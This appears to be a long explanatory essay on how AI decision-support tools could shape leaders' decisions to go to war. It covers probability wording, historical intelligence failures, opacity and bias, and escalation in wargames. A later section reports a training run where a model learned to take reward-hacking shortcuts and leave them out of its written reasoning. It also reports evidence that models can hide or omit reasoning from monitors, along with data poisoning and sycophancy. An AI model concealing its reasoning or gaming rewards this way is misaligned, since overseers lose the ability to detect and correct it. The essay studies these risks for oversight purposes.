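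Sherman Kent, a historian who ran the CIA's office for national estimates, discovered that people interpret such words very differently. In March 1951 his office wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind, and Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

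In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed fixed meanings. "Almost certain" would stand for about 93%, "probable" for about 75% and "probably not" for about 30%. Some colleagues disliked the idea, and he nicknamed them the poets, as opposed to the mathematicians. The US intelligence agencies now have an official scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, usually shortened to ICD 203, which sets standards for analysis. Its 2015 version gives these meanings:

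| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also bars analysts from putting a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence. The probability concerns the event and confidence concerns the quality of the evidence, so an analyst can have high confidence that an attack is unlikely.

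A scale of probability terms works only if readers know what each term means. In an experiment from the 1970s, 23 NATO officers used to reading intelligence reports put a percentage on each of a set of sentences that differed only in the expression of probability. They largely agreed on "better than even" but gave widely different figures for most of the others. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle and colleagues, 2019) tested the ICD 203 wording on 924 people online. Without a guide, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. Letting readers open the table in another window or see the range by hovering over a word made little difference. Printing the range in brackets after the words raised the match to 66%. The volunteers were not presidents or generals, but adding the ranges to a report takes almost no effort.

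Even if used perfectly, the scale would not convey the invented warning adequately. An alarm with a 1% chance of being right falls into the band "almost no chance", which a busy leader would take as a reason to stop reading. Last week's figure, one in 10,000, is below the bottom of the scale. The official words cannot express a hundredfold increase in a small risk of catastrophe, so in this case the summary needs to give the numbers.

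The best-known example of a vague phrase causing harm is the US estimate before the Bay of Pigs. Early in 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to assess a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. Brigadier General David Gray, who led the review, and his group thought the odds were about 30 to 70 against success, but they put no figure in their paper. They wrote that the plan had a "fair chance of ultimate success". Gray meant that the chance was not very good, but Kennedy apparently took the phrase as encouragement. In April about 1,400 exiles landed, and within three days Castro's forces had killed more than 100 of them and captured nearly 1,200.

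The 30% figure was lost between the working group and the president, and Gray, who knew it, was not the person briefing him. The chiefs had also assessed a landing near Trinidad, which the planners later moved to the Bay of Pigs, so the phrase was still in use after the plan it described had changed. It is less clear that "30%" would have stopped Kennedy, because the CIA was pressing hard for the operation and he had other reasons to go ahead.

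### The commander's judgement

A commander who receives the summary adds a view of what the armed forces could do about the threat and how that might turn out, which the analysts cannot provide. To examine how commanders form such views, the philosopher Karina Vold draws on a study based on 30 interviews with serving and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers, which found that they rely on professional judgement, discretion and intuition. By intuition she means an expert's ability to see quickly which features of a complicated situation matter, as a radiologist does with an X-ray.

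Intuition of this kind applies only to the field in which someone acquired it. Developing it takes practice, a setting where failure is safe, and attention to why a plan worked. Commanders can get all of this from exercises and campaigns, but they get almost none of it for the decision to start a war, which few of them ever face twice. A general may be excellent at judging whether a bridge will hold but no better than a diplomat at judging whether a neighbouring state is bluffing.

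Vold sees three ways for AI to support this intuition without replacing it. First, software could compare courses of action, taking account of terrain, weather, both sides' forces and civilians in the area, and give the commander a short ranking. This would matter most when time is short. A US Army handbook lets commanders with very little time develop a single plan, chosen largely by intuition. Second, software could help commanders picture the situation, for instance by diagramming how its parts relate. Third, wearable devices could warn commanders of exhaustion, since tired people do not always know how tired they are. Advisers who gathered in the White House Situation Room on 12 September 2001 had eyes puffy from lack of sleep.

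She does not recommend that governments adopt any of this, and leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the risks. In her brief for Erskine's report, she also warns that such a tool can become part of how its user thinks, so that a change or failure in the software affects the user's own judgement.

A commander who receives only the software's top three options cannot tell that it ranked a naval blockade fourth, or never included one. The planning staff could notice the omission if they had listed their own options before looking at the software's.

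*AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes an early experiment that shows how hard it can be to check a machine's plan. Eight US Army majors and lieutenant colonels took part at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. After a day that included four hours of training, two groups of four planned a brigade operation, one by hand and the other with AI tools. They swapped methods the next day. With the tools, the officers sketched a plan on a map and described it in words, and the software worked out a detailed schedule of tasks, routes, supplies and losses. The tools could have cut several hours from planning.

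Officers in the planning-aid experiment wanted one simple way to enter a plan. Müller and colleagues, who date the experiment to 2003, take this as a sign that users may prefer simple outputs too. The software presented its schedule in a familiar type of military table, but the table was so large and detailed that the officers struggled to understand it.

Even so, the officers changed only 10–15% of the entries. Rasch and colleagues take this as agreement with the rest, but it is weak evidence of agreement if the officers could not follow what they were approving. The finished plans compared well with those made by hand, and the researchers found no sign that the tools made the officers less imaginative. They did not claim statistical validity, because the study had eight participants and the groups swapped roles. They recommended an animated display, which might have helped the officers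 spot a mistake.

### Briefing the leader

The last step, when an adviser briefs the leader, is usually the shortest. The adviser has perhaps ten minutes, chooses the tone and the order of topics, and often adds a recommendation. The leader may not learn that the warning began with software. The leader can still discover a mistake by asking what the warning is based on, if someone in the room knows the answer, which is a reason to have the integrator or the analyst available.

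A leader needs more than a probability to decide what to do. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a US review declassified in 2015, proposed that analysts describe each major explanation of the evidence and give it two weights, the probability that it is correct and the damage if the government wrongly rejects it. This approach suits the invented alarm well. The explanations for the alarm might be an exercise, an attempt at intimidation and a planned attack. The attack is the least likely, but wrongly rejecting it would do by far the most damage.

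This is a reason for more checking and reversible precautions, but not for striking first on a 1% chance. The political scientist Benjamin Zala, writing about nuclear weapons in Erskine's collection, likewise wants states to limit what they use AI-assisted warnings for, and suggests working out evasive manoeuvres as a suitable use. Precautions are also risky, because the neighbour's software may classify dispersed aircraft and recalled troops as preparations for an attack.

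Erskine herself is concerned with how forecasts affect arguments about whether a war is justified, a risk she calls "predicted permissibility". The law and ethics of resorting to force require leaders to judge whether the other side will attack, whether milder measures would work, and whether a war would do more harm than it prevents. These judgements are uncertain, and well-informed people reach different answers. According to Erskine, decision-support systems make the judgements seem more certain than they are and present a single answer where several are defensible, which she calls "singularity". A leader who reads "attack probability 87%" may feel that the software has settled the question of self-defence. War would then look more permissible than it is, and if many states reasoned this way, the international norms that restrain them would weaken.

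Even if the 87% figure is sound, it does not determine whether a state may strike first. That is a legal and moral question at this or any other percentage short of an actual attack, and the software's output does not cover it.

A similar problem arises with the just-war principle that a state should not fight without a reasonable prospect of success. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, notes that success for Ukraine could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. A forecast has to assume one of these, and a summary may not mention which. He argues that software would surely have predicted NATO's military victory in Libya in 2011 but would have given no insight into the country's subsequent collapse. Renic concedes that people also forecast wars badly. Governments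 have long overestimated their chances, and in 2022 both Western and Russian experts expected Ukraine to fall quickly.

No experiment has tested predicted permissibility on leaders deciding on war, and one relevant result points against it. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals the same kind of assessment in either words or numbers. Those who received numbers were less willing to support risky action and more inclined to gather further information. The scenarios were invented and the numbers came from human analysts, and readers might defer more to a machine's figure. Still, the result suggests that removing figures from briefings would be the wrong response to Erskine's warning. Leaders need the figure along with its range, the assumptions behind it and the rival explanations.

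### The Soviet computer model

In the 1980s a computer system called RYaN gave the Soviet leadership a score to inform decisions about war. The name came from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and the system was also called VRYAN, with the word "surprise" in front. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a special KGB unit ran the program, which was meant to measure the balance of power objectively and warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak relative to the United States that a pre-emptive Soviet attack might be justified. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the review as finding that the Soviets were "highly dependent" on the model, which used more than 40,000 weighted elements.

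According to the review, the program fixed the combined military, economic and political power of the United States at 100. Its specialists considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and comfortable at 70. The danger line was 40, and by 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45. The Politburo, the party leaders who ruled the Soviet Union, received reports about once a month.

A score of 45 results from thousands of decisions about what to count and how much weight to give it, and the number doesn't show them. Different weights could have produced 55 from the same facts. The danger line was also a political choice, although it looked like an instrument reading. Erskine fears a similar problem with far more complex machines.

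Alongside the model, the KGB ordered its officers abroad to collect signs that the West was preparing a surprise attack. Most of what the public knows about these officers comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. Moscow told the London office to watch for lights on late at the Ministry of Defence and for blood donation drives. By Gordievsky's account, he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming, but they reported alarming details because headquarters had asked for them. Headquarters then took the reports as a reason to worry more and ask for more. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study, adds that the KGB abandoned proper tradecraft and relied heavily on East German intelligence. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, carried out his orders but later called the exercise a burdensome waste of time.

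These officers were the people best placed to notice the error, but they left their own disbelief out of their reports. It is not publicly known how much their observations contributed to the 40,000 elements of the computer model, so their effect on the score is also unknown.

Historians also dispute how frightened Soviet leaders were. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The board studied hundreds of documents, conducted more than 75 interviews, and concluded that the United States may inadvertently have put relations "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that fought for 12 years to have the review released, considers the war scare real. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles 2020) uses archives from former Warsaw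 Pact countries to argue that RYaN was far from operational during Able Archer and that Soviet-bloc observers followed the exercise calmly. Both positions could be partly right, because Soviet leaders could have feared an American attack in general without mistaking this exercise for one. The evidence does not show that the computer brought the world close to war.

American analysts were overconfident even without a model. A CIA analysis from December 1983, later published by the National Security Archive, asserted that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war. Two formal estimates in May and August 1984 strongly rejected the idea that Soviet leaders saw a real danger of imminent conflict, and dismissed their statements as propaganda. The board found that the evidence did not support such certainty and that the president received assessments that understated the risk. The board's confidence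 came partly from information the analysts did not have in 1984, but its main complaint was about their method, because they had defended one strong conclusion and explained away the facts that did not fit.

### AI as a source of other explanations

Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes address this failing with their proposal that AI could help leaders see an adversary's fear. In their brief for Erskine's report, they say leaders need "security dilemma sensibility", the ability to recognise both that fear and their own part in causing it. An AI system could search past and current data for patterns that analysts have overlooked, and so suggest that a threatening move is defensive. Wheeler and Holmes try out the idea on cases including Able Archer.

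*Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, Scimex's summary of an article by Wheeler and Holmes, says that AI offers an unemotional perspective and can help decipher an adversary's multiple motives, but cannot experience fear or trust. Wheeler and Holmes accept that AI cannot replace personal contact between leaders, and worry that governments might rely on data at the expense of diplomacy.

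Others see similar benefits. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that AI in early warning could reduce the risk of unintended escalation if it gave leaders more time to decide. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate, while people keep control of launch decisions. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* predicts that the technology will matter most by changing how people think about escalation and bargaining. Rasch and colleagues similarly argued that staff who can work out a battle plan in minutes have time to examine unusual ones.

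What staff ask an AI tool for largely determines whether it widens or narrows a leader's view. The same language model can produce one forecast with a percentage, or the three best explanations of a neighbouring state's behaviour with the evidence against each. The explanations take a few more minutes to read and are harder to fit into half a page, so staff under pressure will tend to ask for the forecast.

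The war scare also suggests that such a tool could offer an explanation without changing the official estimate. By 1984 US intelligence knew that the KGB had told its offices abroad to look for American war preparations, and that Soviet missile submarines were ready to fire at shorter notice. In June the national intelligence officer for warning set out many of these facts in a memorandum, which the CIA director forwarded to President Ronald Reagan. The memorandum offered the explanation that Wheeler and Holmes hope AI would supply, but the August estimate did not adopt it and repeated May's conclusion in almost identical language.

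## When integrators cannot follow the system's reasoning

A leader who receives an AI-based warning will probably ask for the reasons behind it, and the integrator may be unable to give them. The supplier may have kept the data and design secret, the integrator may lack the training to understand what the supplier did disclose, or the computation may be too complicated for anyone to trace. People call all of these opacity. A better contract solves the secrecy and training solves the lack of knowledge, but neither makes the computation traceable.

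### Secrecy, lack of training and untraceable computation

Jenna Burrell drew this distinction in 2016 for algorithms in general, and *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) extends it to the whole process in which an organisation uses them.

Secrecy is the most ordinary problem. According to Müller and colleagues, developers provide almost no documentation with off-the-shelf language models, so a government has to work out for itself how the models behave. The political scientist Sarah Logan writes in the policy report compiled by Erskine that commercial firms dominate the collection of training data and have little incentive to cooperate with intelligence agencies. An agency that buys their data cannot easily check whether it is credible or whether an outsider has tampered with it.

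The integrator's best remedy is the contract with the supplier. In the same report, Ashley Deeks recommends that Australia's defence department require its contractors to give it good visibility into a system's data sets, training and limitations. The integrator has to ask for this before the government signs, because a supplier has little reason to provide it afterwards. A small ministry may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. It could instead choose a model whose weights anyone can download, which allows closer testing, but the developers of such models often withhold the training data.

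A system can be opaque to one person and clear to another because their training differs. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which focuses on military uses, stresses that opacity depends on the user as well as the system. A lawyer working as an integrator may receive a complete test report and not notice that the error rates come from a different region. An engineer would notice, but might not know that armies also take field hospitals on exercises.

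Integrators can take a course, ask the developer to go through the report with them, or bring in a colleague who knows the part of the subject they don't. Software that explains AI output is less useful than it might seem. Müller and colleagues point out that research on such software often assumes users with good technical knowledge, which most ministers and many generals do not have.

Training cannot remove the remaining kind of opacity. A language model performs billions of computations for every word it writes, and its developers can read each number but do not know what most of them contribute to the answer. According to *Practical Judgment*, people may be unable to trace a system's workings because scientists do not yet know the mathematics or natural laws involved, because the system has many connected layers whose relation to the task people cannot identify, or because it rewrites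 its own program while running.

An integrator can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing a simpler system where it does the job equally well. Adding an explanation feature to a complex system is no substitute. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) warns that systems with such features can be just as opaque as systems without them. If the job requires a system whose reasoning cannot be traced, the integrator can test it from the outside and restrict what the organisation uses it for.

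*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* adds "unwitting opacity", which arises when the people who build and use a system don't think to record something that later matters. Suppose an official lowers the threshold for an alarm after a minister complains about a missed warning, and the number of alarms doubles. If nobody writes down the change, an inquiry could have full access to the model and still not learn why the number rose. This kind of opacity is the easiest to prevent, because it only requires a note of who changed what and why.

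### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they give an answer. This often improves the answer, because the model can use what it has already written as input for the next step. Integrators can read the chain of thought, so it seems to solve the problem that they cannot trace the model's computation.

A model's explanation is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer, but nothing guarantees that it does. The model learned to explain itself from people's explanations of their own work, and its internal computation can proceed differently. An explanation requested afterwards deserves even more caution, because the model has already given its answer.

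Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example of a model's explanation differing from the process that produced its answer. Researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, while it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the total and another that determined its last digit, which together gave the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described adding the units and carrying the 1, a correct method taught in schools but not the one it had used.

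When the researchers gave Claude a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number, it sometimes reported a calculation that they could find no trace of inside the model. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led to the hint. Similarly, a planner who writes "we think they will attack in May" at the top of a request may get back an argument that the attack will come in May.

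Some of the written reasoning was accurate. For the square root of 0.64, the researchers found inside the model the intermediate step it had written down. They also asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced an internal step for "Texas" on the way to "Austin". When they replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is strong evidence that the step contributed to the result.

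Müller and colleagues suggest that integrators compare a model's explanation with its internal reasoning. The aim is sensible, but Anthropic's method for tracing this reasoning captured only a fraction of the computation. People also needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, and an intelligence file runs to thousands. The integrator would also need access to the model's internals, which suppliers of closed models do not normally give.

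An easier test doesn't require access to the model's internals. Anthropic added hints about the answers, some deliberately wrong, to test questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, then checked whether the models mentioned a hint when they had used it. Claude did so in about 25% of cases and R1 in about 39%. An older Anthropic paper, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, inserted mistakes into the written steps to see whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on the steps in some tasks and mostly ignored them in others. These models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the tests would work on new models too.

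Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the model learned to take shortcuts. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. Dragan and Popa explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the written reasoning too. A model can avoid such a penalty by leaving the shortcut out of its written reasoning.

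According to results quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run without the accidental penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to mention them less.

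This was one small run, so it does not show how often commercial training has the same effect. But it gives integrators a reason to ask suppliers whether training rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning.

Models also have less need to write their reasoning down. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

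One of its tests required models to solve mathematics problems without any written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a competition-level student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The best earlier model in the test solved only problems that would take about six minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

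Recent models were also better at omitting particular content from their written reasoning when the researchers told them to, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. Even a harmless instruction, such as keeping legal points out of a military summary, could therefore remove a factor from the reasoning an integrator reads without removing its influence on the answer.

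OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models which predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

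Advice on war differs from a mathematics problem, and nobody has measured how much of it a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. Still, a recommendation that once came with two pages of reasoning may soon come with two lines, and its quality may not change. An integrator can use written reasoning to find mistakes, such as a false date or a misread report, whether or not it shows how the model reached its recommendation. But the integrator cannot tell a leader that a factor played no part just because the model did not mention it.

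### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Experiments suggest that explanations often make readers less likely to notice bad advice, though even an unfaithful explanation could be useful if it helped them notice it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Those who saw an explanation with the answer relied on the model more, whether it was right or wrong. They relied on wrong answers less when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

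This agrees with an older result. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct.

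Explanations can help when they make the AI's answer easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with 731 people, many of whom had to find the way out of a maze. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify. They checked the answer when doing so took less effort than solving the problem themselves.

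All these tasks had correct answers that the researchers knew, and the participants were not officers or ministers. Deciding whether to attack a neighbouring country is much more like the law-school questions, where the reader has to follow an argument, than like the maze. Fluent reasons are therefore likely to make a staff officer more confident but no better at spotting errors. References to documents that the officer can open are more promising, but they help only if someone reads the documents.

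### A recommendation to strike first

Suppose the government in the earlier example gives a language model 40 intelligence reports and asks how to respond to the alarm about its neighbour. The model recommends an air strike on four of the neighbour's air bases within 48 hours and gives its reasons in a clear page that cites 12 of the reports. According to the model, the neighbour has moved fuel and field hospitals to the border and cancelled military leave, as it did before it attacked in an earlier war. The model adds that if the government waits, it may lose much of its air force on the ground.

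The integrator and an analyst first check the sources. All 12 reports exist, but the three on cancelled leave all come from one intercepted telephone call. Nothing in the file supports the statement about the earlier war. It may come from the model's training data, or the model may have made it up. Anthropic traced one way that models can make things up. Claude normally declined to answer questions about people it had no information on, but a name it merely recognised could switch off this default, and Claude then gave a plausible but false answer. The name of a well-known general or battle could have the same effect.

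Next they check the page against a list the analyst made, before reading it, of the factors that ought to matter. The page omits three: the neighbour's annual autumn exercise, its recent offer of talks, and the government's own recall of reservists a week earlier, which may have frightened the neighbour. The integrator also asks the model why it recommended a strike rather than moving the aircraft to other airfields. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) describes proposals for such "contrastive" explanations, which are easier for people to understand than a network's internal numbers. The model's answer is generated text, so staff can assess it as an argument but should not treat it as a record of how the model reached its recommendation.

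Finally, the integrator changes details of the request and observes whether the recommendation changes. A model chooses its words partly at random, so a single run proves little. The integrator runs each version 20 times, with these invented results:

| Version of the request | Runs that recommend a strike |
|---|---|
| Original | 14 of 20 |
| Same reports in reverse order | 6 of 20 |
| Countries' names replaced by letters | 13 of 20 |
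| Report on the autumn exercise added | 12 of 20 |

Reversing the order of the reports cuts the recommendations to strike by more than half, although the order should make no difference. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in only about one in 40 such comparisons. Adding the exercise should matter a great deal, because it offers an innocent explanation for the fuel and the hospitals, but it hardly changes the result, and the difference between 14 and 12 could easily be chance. The recommendation therefore depends partly on the order of the reports, which is missing from the page of reasons, and depends less than it should on the facts covered there.

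Passing these tests would not have proved the model's advice right, since a system can give the same bad advice 20 times out of 20. The integrator also cannot test every possible change, and still does not know what in the file or the training data tipped the model towards a strike. The tests also cannot show whether the neighbour's leaders have decided to attack, or whether bombing the air bases would prevent a war or start one, though a human adviser would not know either of these things.

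The integrator can tell the leader that the software recommended a strike in 14 of 20 runs, that the result changed with the order of the papers, and that one of the four reasons has no source. The neighbour may still be a threat. The trucks and hospitals are still at the border, and the analysts now have to assess them without relying on the recommendation. They should also question the 48-hour deadline, because it came from the same model. If the staff accept it without checking, they may skip the tests that would have exposed the problem.

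### Osoba's argument and the case for testing

Osonde Osoba, who studies the governance of AI, does not think that being able to trace every step of an AI system's recommendation would settle who is accountable for a war. In his brief for Erskine's report, he argues that technical explanations for opacity "will not solve accountability concerns". He regards military decision-making institutions as complex adaptive systems, in which people and machines constantly adjust to each other, and compares them with other such systems.

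The example shows why this is plausible. A perfect trace of the model might show that the first report in the file had too much influence, but not why the ministry bought the model, why a staff officer left out the analyst's doubts, or why the leader agreed. Nobody can trace the computation in a general's brain, yet a parliament can question the general, and a government can dismiss one for reckless advice. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* likewise treats accountability as a relationship between someone who has to answer and a body that can demand answers, such as a court or a regulator.

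According to Erskine and Miller, Osoba therefore proposes a minimal set of governance standards for the use of AI, which he thinks could create an "organisational culture of accountability". He also warns that his remedy could weaken deterrence if a slow review process delays a state's decisions too much.

Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, is more concerned about opacity and argues that progress in AI must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. The two positions are compatible if an explanation is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. They conflict only if accountability is possible with no explanation at all, and Logan thinks it may be. According to Erskine and Miller's summary, she proposes borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law, which allow courts to apportion accountability without internal records or certainty about what happened.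 Courts could use such rules to identify who is to blame after an unjust war, but the rules would not help an adviser who has only hours to decide whether to pass on a recommendation.

Testing and a good track record may also justify that adviser in relying on a system that nobody can explain. Doctors could see that aspirin worked and prescribed it for decades before anyone discovered how. The British directive on defence AI follows the same logic. An explanation that readers cannot verify may even be a worse reason to rely on a system than a good record, because people are easily persuaded by explanations.

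This answer is convincing only where the system has a track record. If a system has made no mistakes in 300 independent cases, one can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1% in cases of the same kind. Software that finds vehicles in satellite images can be tested on that many cases in an afternoon. Assaad and Williams doubt that tests can settle the matter because a model that recommends whether to start a war cannot be tested this way. A record also applies only to one version of a system under particular conditions, so a supplier's update can make it invalid.

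An integrator may be able to vouch for the vehicle count in a briefing but not for the strategy based on it, even when both appear on the same screen. If a recommendation has neither a record nor an explanation that staff can verify, they should give it no weight by itself. They can still investigate its claims, but should tell the leader only the ones they confirm.

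## When integrators cannot detect the system's biases

A system is biased if its mistakes lean in one direction. Suppose two systems each misclassify 10 of 100 foreign troop movements. The first labels five exercises as attack preparations and five attack preparations as exercises. The second labels ten exercises as attack preparations. Both are right 90% of the time, but a government that relies on the second will be too ready to fight. Asking the same question 20 times averages out random variation but doesn't remove the bias. Checking the sources may not expose the bias either, because a slanted recommendation can cite accurate facts.

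### Where the bias comes from

Language models learn largely from web pages, many of them in English, because developers can collect these in bulk. This gives a model much more text about a dispute between two countries with large English-language presses than about a border dispute in Central Asia, and outsiders wrote some of the text about the latter. The documents that would matter most, such as the minutes of a rival's war cabinet, are not online.

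Sarah Logan, an academic and former Australian government intelligence analyst, argued in a seminar outlined in Australian National University's *Tell Me What You Don't Know* (2024) that intelligence analysis inherently suffers from scarce information and scarce knowledge, and that language models would compound both. According to the university's *Discussing AI, Automated Systems, and the Future of War Seminar Series*, she blames changes in intelligence work since September 2001 and the rise of private data companies. An analyst with few reports on a closed country has an obvious reason to ask a model for help. The model probably has the same gap, but it produces a fluent answer anyway.

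Decisions to go to war are rare, and crises that ended in war are much better documented than many that ended without it. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that researchers in international relations have also written more about how states escalate than about how they back down, and that models trained on this literature lean towards escalation. They offer this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

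Data also go out of date. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, point out that models for predicting shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Armies change their habits too. If a neighbour now holds twice as many exercises as when developers collected the data, the system will consistently report too many threats. Old data can also mislead people who choose targets, as in the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. In future, models may learn from reports that earlier models helped to write, and Müller and colleagues expect this to make the models worse over time.

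An adversary may also plant false or slanted text where developers will collect it. This text is hard to find because it may affect the output only when a request mentions a particular country or weapon. In Erskine's policy report, Ashley Deeks lists poisoned data among the errors that could lead a state to use force by mistake. She thinks a state that did so would probably have broken international law, unless the mistake was honest and objectively reasonable.

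After the first stage of training, developers tune a model using people's ratings of its answers. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the model can learn to agree with its user, and a minister who already favours a strike may receive a well-written case for one. The supplier also decides which data to use, who rates the answers and which topics the model should avoid, and any of these choices can introduce a national outlook. An American company and a Chinese one might make these choices differently without either intending to favour its own country.

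### Early crisis games

To study what a model would advise in a war, researchers use wargames, in which players act as governments in an invented crisis. Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a language model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each country had its own history and aims, and every day it chose among 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting scenarios (a quiet one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

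The researchers scored each action from −2 for a conciliatory step to 60 for a nuclear strike. With the quiet opening, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 over the two weeks. All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation with any opening. In some games, the score rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern they could have used to predict these jumps. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in roughly 0.1–0.2% of their actions.

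The fifth model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual tuning on people's ratings, and about 7% of its actions were nuclear. Its justification for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." This tuning therefore seems to restrain models as well as make them agreeable. Müller and colleagues warn that a long conversation can weaken this restraint, so integrators cannot count on it to last.

Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, play a game about a crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The teams advised the US president on how to respond, first to Chinese militia boats near an American carrier group, and then to an accident in which a new American AI weapon killed some of the militia members. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4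 and GPT-4o simulate such teams in the same game.

People and models agreed more than the earlier study might suggest. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the figure was 10, and for GPT-4o it was 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-3.5 was more likely than the two newer models to fire at the Chinese boats, and more likely still when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. The researchers describe a "farcical harmony" in the simulated team discussions. Whether the instructions described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

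In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, however, Elbaum and Panter (2025) concluded that users could control the problem. They repeated the quiet opening of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. They first lowered its *temperature*, the setting that determines how often a model picks a less probable next word, from 1 to almost zero, which cut the average escalation score by 48%. At the original temperature, instructing the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. The researchers consider calls to restrict such models in national security premature.

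Their experiment shows that a few words can greatly change a model's behaviour. This is useful but also worrying, since a careless or hawkish instruction could presumably change it as much in the other direction. They did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a lower score does not mean better advice. A low temperature setting can hide a bias because it makes the model give its most probable answer nearly every time. If that answer is slanted, repeated runs will look reassuringly consistent.

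### Tests of newer models

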